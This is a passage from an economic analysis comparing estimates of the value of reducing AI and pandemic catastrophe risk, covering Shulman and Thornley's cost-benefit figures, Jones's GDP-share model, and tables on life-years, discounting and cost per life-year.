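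They then list measures such as AI safety research, better protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, that reduction in risk would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

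That version counts lives, but a footnote repeats the calculation in life-years. Valuing each QALY at $100,000 and using the 14.58 billion American life-years from Thornley's spreadsheet gives $412 billion, so the measures still narrowly pass the test.

The estimate drops from $646 billion to $412 billion because the life-year version uses a lower price, not because it converts lives to life-years. If $7 million is the value of a person with 40 years left, each of those years is worth $175,000. At that price, the life-year version gives $721 billion, more than the version that counts lives. Most of the increase comes from the life-year version's larger, projected population. With the same population in both, the gap is about 3%, because the average American has 41.1 years left and the VSL is based on a person with about 40.

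| How to value the lives saved | Benefit of cutting the risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|
| $175,000 per life-year | $721 billion |
| $7 million per life | $646 billion |
| $7 million per life, cut by about a fifth because measured VSLs vary with age | about $510 billion |
| $100,000 per life-year | $412 billion |
| $50,000 per life-year | $206 billion |

The $412 billion is also based on counting every life-year as a full QALY. If ill health reduces the value of those years by 14%, the benefit is about $354 billion, less than the $400 billion cost. But the measures Shulman and Thornley list cost only about $320 billion in total, so the benefit would still exceed that amount.

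They also calculate the benefit to Americans already alive. About 80% of the life-years saved in 2035 would go to this group, so they multiply $646 billion by 80% to get $517 billion. This mixes the two methods. The $646 billion figure is based on valuing every life equally, so it should be multiplied by the group's share of lives saved, about 88%, which gives about $570 billion. The 80% share applies to the life-year version, where it lowers the benefit from $412 billion to $330 billion.

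All of this matters much less than how much the measures reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of that reduction than 0.1. Using it would multiply every figure in the table by five, and even the version with $50,000 per life-year would then pass easily. If the measures cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, every version would fail.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

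Jones asks what share of GDP a country should spend each year on reducing the risk from AI. In his main case, the risk is 1% and arises once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million now and a life ten years from now at $7.5 million after discounting, or about 120 years of consumption.

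The best level of spending is where one more dollar of risk reduction is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. Jones gives a rough formula for it:

share of GDP = value of the lives that spending could save − 1 / (effectiveness × years).

The first term is 1% × ½ × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP. The second is 1 / (½ × 10), or 20%. The formula gives 40%, which is too high for the formula's approximations to hold. The exact answer is 15.8%.

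In Jones's model, life-years matter only through the value of a life. The typical person has 30 years left when the catastrophe comes. If a catastrophe happened ten years from now, people alive today would lose an average of about 35 years each, counting zero for those who had already died. Using 35 years instead of 30 raises spending to about 17.5% of GDP. Lowering the value of a life by a fifth, to reflect how measured VSLs vary with age, reduces it to about 13.4%.

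| Change to Jones's main case | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| World average of 35 years lost after ten years | 17.5% |
| Value of life 20% lower | 13.4% |
| Value of life 50% lower | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |

The best level of spending is zero when even the first dollar would do more good if it were consumed. With Jones's other assumptions, that happens when the risk is below about 0.24%. He also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in the third of runs where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

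Using a flat value of a statistical life (VSL) is a harmless simplification because the model has one representative person and the catastrophe affects everybody. It would matter if a government were choosing between AI safety and children's hospitals.

### How much each assumption matters

People disagree about cost per life-year mostly because they disagree about how much risk a billion dollars can remove. The next table compares several estimates, using the same 372 billion life-years to save for each and ignoring the date of the catastrophe. For Shulman and Thornley, it counts everyone in the world and assumes the catastrophe kills five in nine people at every age.

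| Estimate | Risk removed per $1 billion | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 1.3 in a million | $2,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.1 points | 2.5 in a million | $1,900 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.5 points | 12.5 in a million | $390 |
| $100 million a year for 30 years | 1 in 3,000 | $8 |
| Commenter on Lewis's post | 1 in 1,000 | $2.70 |
| Barry and Melchin | 1 in 700 | $1.90 |

Malaria nets, at $74 per life-year, fall in the middle of this range. Barry and Melchin's model and Lewis's had almost the same number of life-years at stake, 245 and 247 billion, but Barry and Melchin's produced a cost of about £2 per QALY and Lewis's produced $9,200 per life-year. Barry later wrote that the £2 should have been at least one or two orders of magnitude higher. An increase of that size would bring the estimate from well below the cost of nets to roughly the same level.

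The same pattern appears within a single study. Another commenter quotes Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures for biotechnology, which run from $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year at a 5% discount rate, a 40-fold difference. Lowering the discount rate to 1% divides both figures by only about 1.7.

The assumed date of the catastrophe can matter more than any other choice in counting life-years. Risk estimates such as Ord's cover a whole century. If the catastrophe were equally likely at any time in the next 100 years, people alive today would lose about 107 billion life-years on average, less than a third of what they would lose if it happened now. Many quick estimates multiply a century's risk by today's population, so they overstate the value of reducing AI risk by a factor of about 3.5 for someone who counts only people alive now. For someone who expects the danger in the next 20 years, the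 factor is only about 1.3.

These figures also leave out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters, which are much more likely than extinction. A commenter on Lewis's post points out that work to prevent extinction would prevent some of these too, and thinks this could make it ten times as valuable. That is plausible for engineered pandemics, because the same vaccines and surveillance work against smaller outbreaks. It is less clear for AI, because research on keeping control of very capable systems may do little about ordinary accidents and misuse.

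The last table shows how each choice changes the value of AI risk reduction relative to a programme that saves two-year-olds. Each row changes one choice, except the last, which combines the changes from the two rows before it.

| Change | Effect on the relative value of AI risk reduction |
|---|---|
| Count life-years instead of lives | Divide by 1.65 |
| Then use the reference life table for both | Multiply by 1.05 |
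| Or discount both at 3% | Multiply by 1.3 |
| Or use GiveWell's values by age for both | Multiply by 1.2 |
| Or use the reference table for the child only | Divide by 1.2 |
| Correct Lewis's 32.5 years per person to 44.8 | Multiply by 1.4 |
| Catastrophe at a random date in the next 20 years, instead of now | Divide by 1.3 |
| Catastrophe at a random date in the next 100 years, instead of now | Divide by 3.5 |
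| Risk of 10% instead of 1% | Multiply by 10 |
| $1 billion in total removes 1% of the risk, instead of $1 billion a year for a century | Multiply by 100 |
| Both the higher risk and the more effective spending | Multiply by 1,000 |
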